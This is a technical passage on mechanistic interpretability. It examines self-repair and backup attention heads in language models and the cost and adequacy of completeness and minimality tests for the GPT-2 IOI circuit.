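Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

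Researchers gave a language model prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the logit of the model's preferred answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

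To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct contribution of every later layer. When they ablated layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Several late MLPs, which had been lowering the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

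Across 1,209 prompts, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, so ablating a layer that had contributed 1 to the logit lowered the logit by only about 0.3. A layer's direct contribution predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. At that depth, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. The compensation was mostly other components suppressing the logit less, rather than replacing the ablated layer's contribution.

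*The Hydra Effect* studied whole layers and one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on general text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

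"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in several families of models after a head was ablated, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the rest of the model more than made up for the missing head, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. The paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism and identified two that contribute to it.

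One of them is LayerNorm, which divides the model's numbers by a factor based on their overall size before the model computes the logits. A head that supports the right token often pushes in the same direction as other components, so ablating it tends to shrink the total. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller factor, which amplifies everything that remains. In many layers, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication because the percentages varied so much.

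The other is the behaviour of small sets of neurons in the later MLPs. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, after the ablation of one head, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP restored at least 10% of that head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that did the most repair on more than 16% of tokens.

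Self-repair after an ablation doesn't by itself show that a circuit is incomplete, because not all of these mechanisms involve a missing component. A neuron that opposes the head is a missing part that a researcher could add to the circuit, but the circuit and the full model already share the LayerNorm step.

### Backups as counterweights

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the role of the negative name movers in IOI in a similar way. These heads attend to a name that earlier heads have promoted and lower its score. When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with input from a sentence about unrelated names, the negative heads no longer singled out "Mary". The difference between their attention to the two names fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Ablating the name movers therefore also removes much of the suppression that counteracts them.

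*Every Ablation Is a Dose* extends this explanation to self-repair in general. It argues that the components which appear to compensate already respond to the main component in the intact model, usually by opposing it, and that an ablation merely releases them. The paper calls these components counterweights.

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the component present and with it gone, so it cannot distinguish a part that switches on from one that responds in proportion. The researchers therefore varied the signal gradually. For IOI, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in which name had which role, and blended the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on the two sentences. They called the strength of the original signal the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the two heads have their normal output, at λ = 0 they favour neither name, and at λ = −1 they have the output that belongs to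 the other sentence. At each dose, they measured the contribution of a later head r and fitted a straight line:

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here Eᵣ is how much the logit difference falls when the experimenter replaces r's output with its output on the partner sentence. The term ownᵣ is r's contribution at dose zero, and the slope γᵣ measures how much that contribution depends on the two name movers. A straight line with a negative slope means that the contribution grows steadily as the signal weakens. If a head switched on only after the signal fell below some level, its contribution would stay flat and then rise.

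By the paper's count, ten heads of the published circuit are in layers later than the two name movers and could respond to the change. Seven of them responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The fitted lines also predicted the results at two intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, seven times that of the next head. The response of 11.10, the other negative name mover, was curved but became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the output of 10.7.

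The results for the eight original backups are less uniform. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the two name movers, so the method could not test them.

| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Slope | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | Not measured | Not tested |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | −0.004 | No, flat |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | −0.012 | No, flat |
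| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Favours the repeated name | −0.127 | Yes |
| 9.7 | Favours the repeated name | Not measured | Not tested |

The account is thus weakest for the four heads that most resemble spare name movers. Two did not respond measurably, one responded weakly, and the experiment could not reach the fourth. But the two that did not respond measurably also did not behave like backups in this experiment, possibly because the third name mover, 10.0, was left intact, whereas Wang and colleagues had ablated all three.

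A negative slope shows only that a head contributes more as the two name movers weaken, not that it opposes the right name in the intact model. An idle backup that took over gradually would also have a negative slope. Head 10.0 has a slope of −0.055 even though it is a name mover and supports the right name in the intact model. The IOI evidence therefore gives good reason to think that the heads respond gradually. The case that they oppose the right name in the intact model is strong for head 10.7, which the original sweep had already found working against that name, but weaker for the backups.

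The slopes suggest that head 10.7 matters more than the backups the experiment could measure. Reducing the dose from 1 to 0 raises its contribution by 0.89, compared with a combined 0.25 for the four backups that follow the line. But the classification of the weaker heads depends on which data the fit includes. When the researchers left out the intact model, two of the heads no longer qualified, and a head in layer 8 newly qualified even though the name movers cannot influence it.

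The broader evidence comes from a task in which four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. The researchers examined 81 neurons and other small units that the main components could influence. Of these, 68 responded linearly, 52 with a negative slope, which made them counterweights, and 16 with a positive slope. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked. This is much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure suggests, but the researchers altered only one or two neurons, while Rushing and Nanda ablated whole heads. The paper makes a good case that gradual responses are common, but it covers only one task in large models and one small circuit in GPT-2.

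If the account is right, some compensating components should be easier to find than they would be if every backup stayed inactive until other heads failed. Testing heads one at a time will reveal a head that works against the answer in the intact model, as it did with both negative name movers, but it will miss a head that contributes almost nothing until others fail, whether that head then responds gradually or suddenly.

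### Whether an idle component counts as used

Researchers disagree about whether a backup head belongs in a complete circuit. Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation of their hypothetical OR model should include both chains because the model uses both. This is easy to accept, since each chain produces the right answer. A backup that is idle in the intact model is a harder case. Suppose two people throw stones that hit a window at the same moment. If either person were removed, the window would still break. The same is true if one person throws while the other holds a stone ready in case the first misses, but then only the person who threw broke the window.

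McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acts in the intact model or the layer that compensates after an ablation is responsible for the output. They leave the question open but suggest using actual causality, a framework for deciding what caused a particular event. Rushing and Nanda find the ablated component just as hard to classify. If a head makes a large direct contribution but removing it does not change the output, one could call the head irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

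One argument for including the backups is that an explanation should predict what happens when the model is changed. A circuit without them predicts that ablating the three name movers will destroy the behaviour, but doing so weakens it by only 5%. Anyone relying on that circuit to disable the behaviour would fail. Adding heads that matter only after an ablation can also make a circuit respond more like the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) added such heads and reduced a measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

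The backups may also be idle only because of the prompts that researchers chose. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads do move names on more general text, with nothing ablated. When they gave the backups the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names in IOI too. They suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that the earliest one to do it signals to the others that the task is done. If so, "name mover" and "backup" mostly describe which head acts first on a particular prompt, rather than two kinds of head. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed, however, and Rushing and Nanda note that previous token and induction heads do not seem to have such replacements.

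The main argument against including the backups is that ablation puts the model in a state that may not arise from any input. The model was never trained to behave sensibly in that state, so its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works. An apparent repair can also be a side effect of LayerNorm's arithmetic. On this view, the backups should not be listed as part of the IOI mechanism, because the mechanism should include only what the model does without intervention.

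The search for backups also has no obvious stopping point. The eight backups are the heads that passed a 2% threshold after three particular heads were ablated. A lower threshold would have included more heads, and ablating a different set might have revealed others. If every head that matters after some ablation counts as used, the circuit could grow to include much of the model.

Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness supports including the backups, because a circuit without them stops behaving like the model as soon as the name movers are removed from both. But someone who only wants to know how the intact model answers ordinary IOI prompts can reasonably reject that definition and leave most of the backups out. The choice therefore depends largely on what the explanation is for. Listing the backups as a separate class, as Wang and colleagues did, serves both purposes if the researcher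 also states which ablation revealed them.

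## Testing the IOI circuit for completeness

Adding the backup name movers to the circuit repaired one omission, but removing some other combination of heads could expose another. The completeness criterion covers every such combination. Testing one set K of the circuit's heads takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the test prompts, overwriting only the heads in K with their saved averages. The mean logit difference is F(M∖K).
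2. Run the model on the same prompts, overwriting the heads in K and every head outside the circuit. The mean logit difference is F(C∖K).
3. Subtract one score from the other. The size of the gap is the incompleteness score of K.

### The cost of the full test

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 subsets, including the empty set and the whole circuit. The full test needs two evaluations per subset, or 134,217,728 in total. At one second per evaluation, it would take about four years and three months, while the sufficiency test would take two seconds.

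With 26 heads, 100 processors could finish this search in about 16 days, because no evaluation depends on the result of another and they can all run in parallel. Wang and colleagues called the search computationally intractable, which is slightly too strong for a circuit of this size. But each additional head doubles the work. The abstract of the 2023 conference version gives 28 heads instead of 26, which would raise the total from about 4 years of processor time to 17. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tests a set of 67 heads in a newer model, and a full completeness test of those heads would take about nine trillion years at the same speed.

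The heads interact so irregularly that a small gap for one set doesn't guarantee small gaps for related sets, so a researcher can't use that result to skip the others. According to an appendix of the IOI paper, the isolated circuit scores 1.91 without name movers 9.9 and 10.0. Removing the third name mover as well raises the score to 2.11, although that head normally supports the right name.

Even after finishing the search, the researcher would have to measure the sets with the largest gaps again on new prompts. Each score is an estimate from a sample of prompts, so the largest of 67 million estimated gaps is likely to be an overestimate. If every gap had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest would almost certainly exceed 0.5 even if the circuit and the model agreed perfectly.

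### Random sets and whole classes

Wang and colleagues instead looked for bad sets in three ways. They drew ten sets at random, removed each of the seven classes of heads in turn, and ran a greedy search that built sets one head at a time.

In a uniform random draw, each head has an even chance of being in K, so K typically contains about half of the circuit. An experimenter can instead remove a whole class of heads, meaning every head in the circuit that does a particular job. The isolated circuit should then do badly. If the full model still does well without those heads, something outside the circuit is probably doing that job.

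The random sets and the classes all gave small gaps, which suggested to Wang and colleagues that their circuit was complete. Testing these 17 sets takes 34 evaluations, or about half a minute at one second each.

The paper does not define a "small" gap, and the word seems generous for the name movers. Ablating all three lowers the model's score by 5%, to about 3.4. The appendix gives the circuit a score of 2.11 after the same removal, a gap of about 1.3. However, the intact circuit scores 2.62 in the appendix and 3.10 in the main text, so the figures may come from slightly different measurements. Adding that 0.48 difference to the ablated circuit's score still leaves a gap of about 0.8, well above the 0.46 measured with no heads removed. The circuit's backup heads therefore seem to make up for less of the loss than the whole model does.

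The same tests easily show that the naive circuit, the 13-head version that did better on sufficiency, is incomplete. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, the model kept a much higher score than the naive circuit did. Without the name movers, for example, the naive circuit has no heads left to copy a name to the output, but the model still has its backups. The naive circuit is small enough to test without sampling, since it has only 8,192 subsets. The full test would take 16,384 evaluations, or about four and a half hours.

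### The greedy search

A greedy search makes whichever single change looks best at each step and never reverses it. The appendix gives this procedure:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Draw k heads at random from those still in the circuit. For the 26-head circuit k is 10, and for the naive circuit it is 5.
3. Calculate a score for each of the k heads, as if that head joined K.
4. Add the head with the highest score to K.
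5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times and return K.

Wang and colleagues ran this ten times and kept the five sets with the largest incompleteness scores, including sets from intermediate steps. The runs differ because of the random draw in step 2. They chose the two values of k to make both searches about equally random. The first step of each search covers 38% of the circuit's heads.

It is not entirely clear which score they used in step 3. According to the main text, the search maximises the incompleteness score, so the score of a candidate head v should be:

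|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(M∖(K∪{v}))|

The appendix of the 2022 version prints a different formula:

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

The printed formula compares the ablated circuit before and after v is removed, and leaves out the full model. It can therefore favour a different head from the formula implied by the main text. Suppose the circuit scores 3.1 and the model 3.6. Removing head a lowers both scores by 2, while removing head b lowers only the circuit's score, by 1. The printed formula gives 2 for a and 1 for b, so the search would choose a. The formula implied by the main text measures the gap between circuit and model, which is 0.5 after removing a and 1.5 after removing b, so the search would choose b.

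The printed expression may be a mistake, since the paper uses the same one to measure minimality. The file that generates the completeness plots in Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, the code released with the paper, should show which score the search used. The main result stands either way, because a set with a large gap disproves completeness however the researcher found it. A search that maximised the wrong quantity could easily have missed sets with even larger gaps.

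The appendix does not give N, but one of the sets it lists has seven heads, so N was at least 7. If N was 10, a search using the incompleteness score takes 20 evaluations per step and 2,000 over the ten runs, or about 33 minutes at one second each. The printed formula needs only the circuit's score for each candidate, so even with one extra evaluation of the model per step to measure the gap, the search takes about 1,100 evaluations in total. Either way, it considers at most 1,000 of the 67 million sets.

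That was enough to find sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. (The circuit's sufficiency score is also 87%, but only by coincidence.) By the paper's own definition, then, the 26-head circuit is incomplete. The appendix lists four of the sets:

| Set | Size | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Name movers 9.6 and 9.9; induction heads 5.5 and 5.8; previous token head 2.2 |
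| 2 | 6 | Name mover 9.9; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10; S-inhibition head 8.6; induction head 5.8; previous token head 4.11 |
| 3 | 4 | Negative name mover 10.7; induction head 5.5; previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 |
| 4 | 7 | Name mover 9.9; negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10; backup name mover 11.2; duplicate token head 3.0; induction head 5.8; previous token head 2.2 |

Wang and colleagues could not easily interpret these sets because each one mixes heads from several classes. If a gap appears after every name mover is removed, the obvious explanation is that the model contains another name mover. If it appears after set 2 is removed, the model might contain a replacement for any of five kinds of head, or the removed heads might matter only in combination. Three of the sets also include negative name movers, whose removal tends to raise the score. In the appendix, removing both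 raises the isolated circuit's score from 2.62 to 4.07, which allows a larger gap when other heads are also removed.

One possible clue is that all four sets contain at least one induction head and one previous token head. Four random sets of the same sizes would all do so only about once in 500 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because a greedy search does not pick heads at random and some of the sets may come from the same run. Still, a sensible next step would be to look outside the circuit for other heads that help the model detect the repeated name.

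Following this up would take little computing. A set of seven heads has 128 subsets, so 256 evaluations would show which of the seven are needed to produce the gap. A researcher could then ablate those heads and repeat the path patching sweep over the rest of the model, which would take at most 144 measurements. Wang and colleagues left the question to future work.

The greedy search found gaps in the naive circuit about as large as those in the 26-head circuit. The 26-head circuit therefore matches the model more closely than the naive circuit does on typical sets, but not on the worst sets found, and the definition of completeness depends on the worst sets. Both kinds of test were needed, because the greedy search gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit, and the tests on random sets and classes did not reveal that it was incomplete.

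### How much a sample can rule out

Suppose 1% of the sets, or about 671,000, have large gaps. A random draw misses these bad sets 99% of the time, so ten draws all miss with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. More generally, if a share p of the sets is bad, n random draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It takes roughly 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad set.

| Share of sets that are bad | Chance that ten draws miss them all | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
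|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 29,956 |
| A single set | Almost 100% | About 64 million, without repeats |

Ten clean draws therefore show only that, with 95% confidence, no more than 26% of the sets are bad. With 299 clean draws, that limit would have fallen to 1%, and the test would have taken 598 evaluations, or about ten minutes at one second each. But the definition allows no bad sets, and ruling them all out requires the full search.

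Uniform draws also rarely produce sets as small as those the greedy search found. More than 90% of draws contain between 9 and 17 heads, while the listed greedy sets contain four to seven. Only 1.4% of all subsets have seven heads or fewer, so there is an 86% chance that ten random draws include none of them. A researcher could correct for this by choosing the size of K first and then the heads, so that small sets make up a larger share of the sample.

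A greedy search has a different weakness: it can miss heads that matter only when removed together. Suppose two heads in a circuit, a and b, can each do the same job, and the model has a third such head, c, outside the circuit. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, because the other still does the job. Removing both breaks the circuit but not the model, which still has c. At the first step, a and b score no higher than any other head whose removal changes nothing, so the search finds the pair only by luck. Finding no large gaps in the IOI circuit this way would therefore not have established completeness either.

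Disproving completeness is much cheaper, since anyone who has the list of heads in a bad set can check it with two evaluations.

### Objections to the definition

It is debatable whether even the full test would measure completeness. Niels and Iván, who gave the earlier example of a component with constant output, criticised the definition in a post for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research. They accept the informal idea of a complete circuit but argue that the formula does not always capture it.

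One of their complaints is that the test only removes components. They write that, intuitively, the main purpose of a completeness test would be to find out whether adding components could improve the circuit. A defender can answer that the comparison already includes the missing components, because M∖K contains everything outside the circuit. The test reveals a missing route when some K disables the circuit's own route, as happens in the imaginary model with two identical sub-circuits.

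That answer seems right but incomplete, because it does not cover components outside the circuit that cancel each other out. A gap also shows only that the circuit and the model differ, not what to add. A researcher could add each of the 118 outside heads to the circuit in turn, which takes 118 evaluations, and see whether any brings the circuit's score closer to the model's, but trying every combination of those heads would mean testing 2¹¹⁸ sets.

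Niels and Iván also object that the completeness test includes the sufficiency test as the case where K is empty. Any circuit that fails on sufficiency therefore also fails on completeness, and the second failure provides no new information about how to improve it. They would prefer criteria that measure separate properties.

One could separate the two by comparing only how far each score falls when K is removed. Niels and Iván observe that such a relative version would label some clearly incomplete circuits as complete, and their toy example of backup heads shows how. In that example, component A does half of a task, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other half. The model scores 1 if both halves work and 0.5 if only one does. Now take a circuit that contains B₁ and B₂ but not A:

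| Removed set K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Gap | Fall in the circuit's score | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ and B₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two scores fall by the same amount in every row, so the relative test would pass a circuit that omits half of the mechanism. The original formula gives a gap of 0.5 every time, which is a good reason to keep the empty set in the definition. Reporting the gap for the empty set separately would deal with most of the objection, because readers could see how much of a large score was there before the researchers removed anything.

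An incomplete circuit is usually missing something, but in one of their examples a circuit becomes complete when a component is removed. Component A does the task perfectly by itself. The model adds A's output to the outputs of two other components, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. The constants cancel, so the model is right and scores 1. The circuit made of A and the +1 component scores 0 because nothing cancels the extra 1, so it fails the completeness test. Removing the +1 component leaves only A, and this smaller circuit passes.

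A defender can point out that adding −1 would also fix the problem, since the circuit made of all three components is complete according to the same table in the post. The failing circuit does lack the part that balances +1 in the model, and a researcher can restore the balance by including both constants or neither. But only one of these choices gives the simplest explanation, and the formula doesn't determine which.

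The example also relies on replacing outputs with zero. Wang and colleagues replaced them with averages instead. A component with constant output would then keep its normal value, and the problem would disappear. The problem returns if the two components vary from prompt to prompt while still cancelling each other, because replacing one with its average leaves the other's variation in place. Niels and Iván note that their example still works when the constants are not perfectly constant. Leaving the negative name movers out of the naive circuit brings its score closer to the model's, which suggests that partial cancellation also occurs in practice.

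As with sufficiency, averaging over prompts can hide disagreements. If the model scores 6 on one prompt and 0 on another, and the circuit scores 0 and 6, the gap between their averages is zero even though they disagree on both prompts. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the absolute gap on each prompt before averaging. This requires no extra runs of the model, only a record of the individual results.

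### How later studies shortened the test

Later studies have mostly kept the word "completeness" but tested fewer sets. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied circuits for entity tracking, in which a model must track which object goes with which description. For its circuit in the model FLoat-7B, it tested 20 random sets and each group of heads, but did not run a greedy search. It called the circuit almost complete, except that removing Group A affected the circuit and the model differently. The paper suggests that the model has additional heads that fetch the right answer, or backup heads that take over.

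This result is useful because a gap for a whole group suggests what kind of head is missing. The random sets are weaker evidence. If 1% of sets were bad, 20 draws would miss them all 82% of the time. The study also reports the average over those sets, while the criterion concerns the worst one. A full test was infeasible because one group alone has 38 heads and therefore about 275 billion subsets.

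In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) quote the original formula but set K only to whole classes of heads. With seven classes, that takes 14 evaluations. They trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences and found new circuits that reached 98.4% to 99.9% of the trained models' scores. But the original IOI circuit also passed the test on classes, and the greedy search then found a gap of 3.09.

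There is more reason for caution with the trained models. Chhabra and colleagues found that self-repair after ablating name mover 9.9 grew with training up to a point, and they suspect that training adds backup heads. More backups would give the model more ways to keep working when the circuit fails, and some of those might appear only when a mixed set is removed.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also states the criterion for every subset and applies it to a circuit for off-by-one addition, where the prompt's examples give each sum as one too high. Its main evidence came from ablating heads. The model then always gave the ordinary sum, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or outputs from an ordinary addition prompt. This is strong evidence that the heads are necessary for the extra step, but it does not test how the circuit and the model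 compare after other removals.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also uses completeness to mean that the chosen heads still perform their function on prompts the researchers did not use to choose them. Testing this guards against a circuit that fits only one sample of prompts. However, this is a test of generalisation, and a circuit could do well on every new prompt even if it omitted a backup route in the model.

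The most drastic shortcut, which Chen and colleagues also take, is to test only for necessity by ablating the entire circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines completeness this way:

Completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The best value is 0, which means that the model without the circuit does no better than a fully ablated one. Makou and colleagues also use "completeness" to mean necessity, but on their scale a good circuit scores close to 1. When they ablated 75 circuits in the Pythia models, accuracy fell to 0.0% for 69 of them and to 0.44% for the other six, which still scored 0.998 for completeness.

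This test takes one new evaluation per circuit and can detect a route that is entirely separate from the circuit. It can easily miss a route that shares components with the circuit, and the naive IOI circuit is probably an example. That circuit contains all four S-inhibition heads but none of the backup name movers, which need the S-inhibition heads to tell the two names apart. Removing those four heads from the 26-head circuit lowers its score to 0.24, even though the backups remain. Wang and colleagues found only a small gap between the circuit and the full model when this class was removed from both, so the full model's score must have fallen to a similarly low level. Ablating the whole naive circuit would disable the same four heads, leaving the backups with little information about which name to choose. The model would then probably fail, and the naive circuit would count as complete.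 Ablating only its three name movers leaves the S-inhibition heads working, so the backups can still act and the test reveals that the circuit lacks them.

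## Testing whether every component is needed

The whole model passes every test of sufficiency and completeness, because it always agrees with itself. A researcher can therefore repair almost any failed circuit by adding more heads, but the circuit then explains less. Requiring minimality, meaning that every component is needed, is meant to prevent this. Researchers use "minimality" for several claims, some of which take fewer than ten evaluations to establish, while others take more than anyone could run.

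### One witness for each head

Wang and colleagues count a head as needed if removing it changes the circuit's score in at least one situation. Testing a head v takes four steps:

1. Choose a set K of other heads in the circuit. K can be empty.
2. Measure the circuit without K, which gives F(C∖K).
3. Measure the circuit without K and without v, which gives F(C∖(K∪{v})).
4. Take the size of the difference as the minimality score of v.

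The formula in the paper's main text leaves K out of one term by mistake, but a figure caption gives it correctly.

For most heads, Wang and colleagues chose K to be the other heads in the same class, so that similar heads could not hide the head's effect. Where that gave a low score, they chose K more carefully. The appendix lists all 26 results, and the following table groups them by class.

| Head v | Set K removed first | Score with v | Score without v |
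|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | None | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Name mover 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Name mover 9.6 | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover 10.7 | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| Negative name mover 11.10 | 10.7 | 3.27 | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition 8.10, 7.9, 8.6, 7.3 | The other three | 1.01, 0.92, 0.86, 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Duplicate token 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The other two | 1.90, 1.66, 1.05 | 0.60 |
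| Previous token 4.11, 2.2 | The other one | 2.28, 1.75 | 1.31 |
| Induction 5.5, 6.9 | The other three | 2.12, 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Induction 5.9, 5.8 | Both negative name movers | 4.07 | 3.33, 3.83 |
| Backup 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2, 9.7 | The name movers and the backups earlier in this row | 2.11, 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 | 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95, 0.81 |
| Backup 11.9, 9.0 | All other name movers, including backups and negatives | 0.45 | 0.41 |

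With two evaluations per head, the table takes 52 evaluations, or less than a minute at one second each. Many rows share a measurement, so 33 evaluations would be enough. Neither count includes sets the researchers may have tried and rejected.

Head 9.9 passes with K empty, since removing it from the intact circuit lowers the score by 0.36, or 10% of F(M). Backup heads 11.9 and 9.0 barely pass. Removing either one lowers the score by 0.04, or about 1% of F(M), and only after every other head that moves names has been removed. Wang and colleagues call an effect of at least 1% non-trivial, though they acknowledge that some heads contribute little. With a 5% threshold and the same choices of K, five heads would have failed, all of them backups.

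Name mover 9.6 passes even though removing it raises the task score, because the minimality score measures the size of the change and ignores its direction. The task score may rise because removing the last name mover also weakens the negative name movers. So a head counts as needed in this test if removing it changes the task score, and such a head may well make the circuit worse at the task.

The first row, where K is empty, also gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, while the main text gives 3.10. At 2.62, the circuit would recover 74% of the model's score instead of 87%. The 0.48 discrepancy is larger than the minimality scores of 15 of the 26 heads. It may matter little, because each minimality score is the difference between two figures in the same table, and an error common to both would cancel. But the 2022 version doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the abstract of the 2023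 version by Wang and colleagues counts 28 heads, so anyone who reuses these figures should state which version they come from.

A difference as small as 0.04 also needs careful measurement. Using the same prompts for both scores removes much of the noise, but if the change still had a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, a standard error of 0.01 would require 2,500 prompts.

Searching for K can also make a useless head look needed, because the largest of many estimated scores is likely to be an overestimate. Measuring the score again for the chosen K on new prompts guards against this and takes only two more evaluations.

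Showing that a head is superfluous takes far more computation, because the researcher must check that removing it makes no difference for any K. The other 25 heads form 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 sets, and each takes two evaluations. At one second each, the 67,108,864 evaluations would take a little over two years. They cover every subset of the circuit, so they would settle the question for all 26 heads. They also make up the half of the full completeness test that is run on the circuit.

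### Components that cancel

A circuit can pass this test without being small. All the heads in the 26-head circuit pass, but the naive circuit matches the intact model more closely with half as many heads. In an example from Niels and Iván, a circuit passes even though it includes the constants +1 and −1, which cancel and leave the correct output of component A.

| Components left | Score |
|---|---|
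| A, −1 and +1 | 1 |
| A and −1 | 0 |
| A and +1 | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| Any set without A | 0 |

Removing any one of the three components from the full set lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each passes the minimality test with K empty. Removing both constants together leaves the score at 1. The full set and A alone are both faithful, complete and minimal under the original definitions, so the three criteria do not identify a single circuit. If the constants varied slightly and added noise, A alone would do the task better, but the larger circuit would still pass.

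Even the circuit made of A and −1 counts as minimal, although it scores 0. Removing −1 raises the score to 1, and as with head 9.6, the improvement is taken as evidence that the component is needed.

Keeping the constants is defensible because the model does compute them, and a researcher who left them out could not predict that ablating +1 alone would break the model. But someone who wants the shortest account of how the model gets the right answer does not need them. Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should calculate the minimality score for every subset of components instead of for each component alone. Removing each pair of heads from the intact IOI circuit would take 325 evaluations, which is easily done, but covering groups of every size would again take 67 million.

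Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. Suppose one treats −1 and +1 as a single component, O, which always outputs 0. Removing O never changes anything, so the circuit made of A and O is not minimal. Splitting O into its two halves makes the circuit minimal, although the computation is the same. The finer division therefore hides superfluous parts, when one would expect it to expose them.

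A finer division can expose them too. If half of A produces all of its output and the other half always outputs 0, the second half fails for every K once A is split. Niels and Iván give a different example, a component Σ that adds the two constants together before A's output joins them. The example doesn't quite work, because Σ passes under the original definition. They argue that Σ is superfluous because removing it takes away a total of 0. That is true when K is empty, but if K contains +1, Σ outputs −1 and makes the answer wrong, so removing it raises the score from 0 to 1.

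The IOI table contains a mild case of the same effect. After head 9.9 is removed, removing 10.0 lowers the score by 0.35, and then removing 9.6 raises it by 0.20. A researcher who treated 10.0 and 9.6 as one component would measure a change of only 0.15, or 4% of F(M), though a different K might produce a larger change.

### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) separates four claims that researchers often call by the same name. All four start from a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness. For IOI, a circuit might pass if its score is within a chosen tolerance of F(M).

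Their example is a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It uses the XOR operation, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ always outputs 0

The network takes the XOR of all six components' values. Two identical values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, which leaves x₂ as the output. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs. Of the 64 subsets of these components, 16 are faithful.

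| Grade | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example | Circuits of this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ | 5 |
| Of smallest size | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | 1 |

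The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ does not. Removing any one component breaks the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ needs both components, because neither gives x₂ by itself. It is still twice the size of the smallest circuit, v₁ alone.

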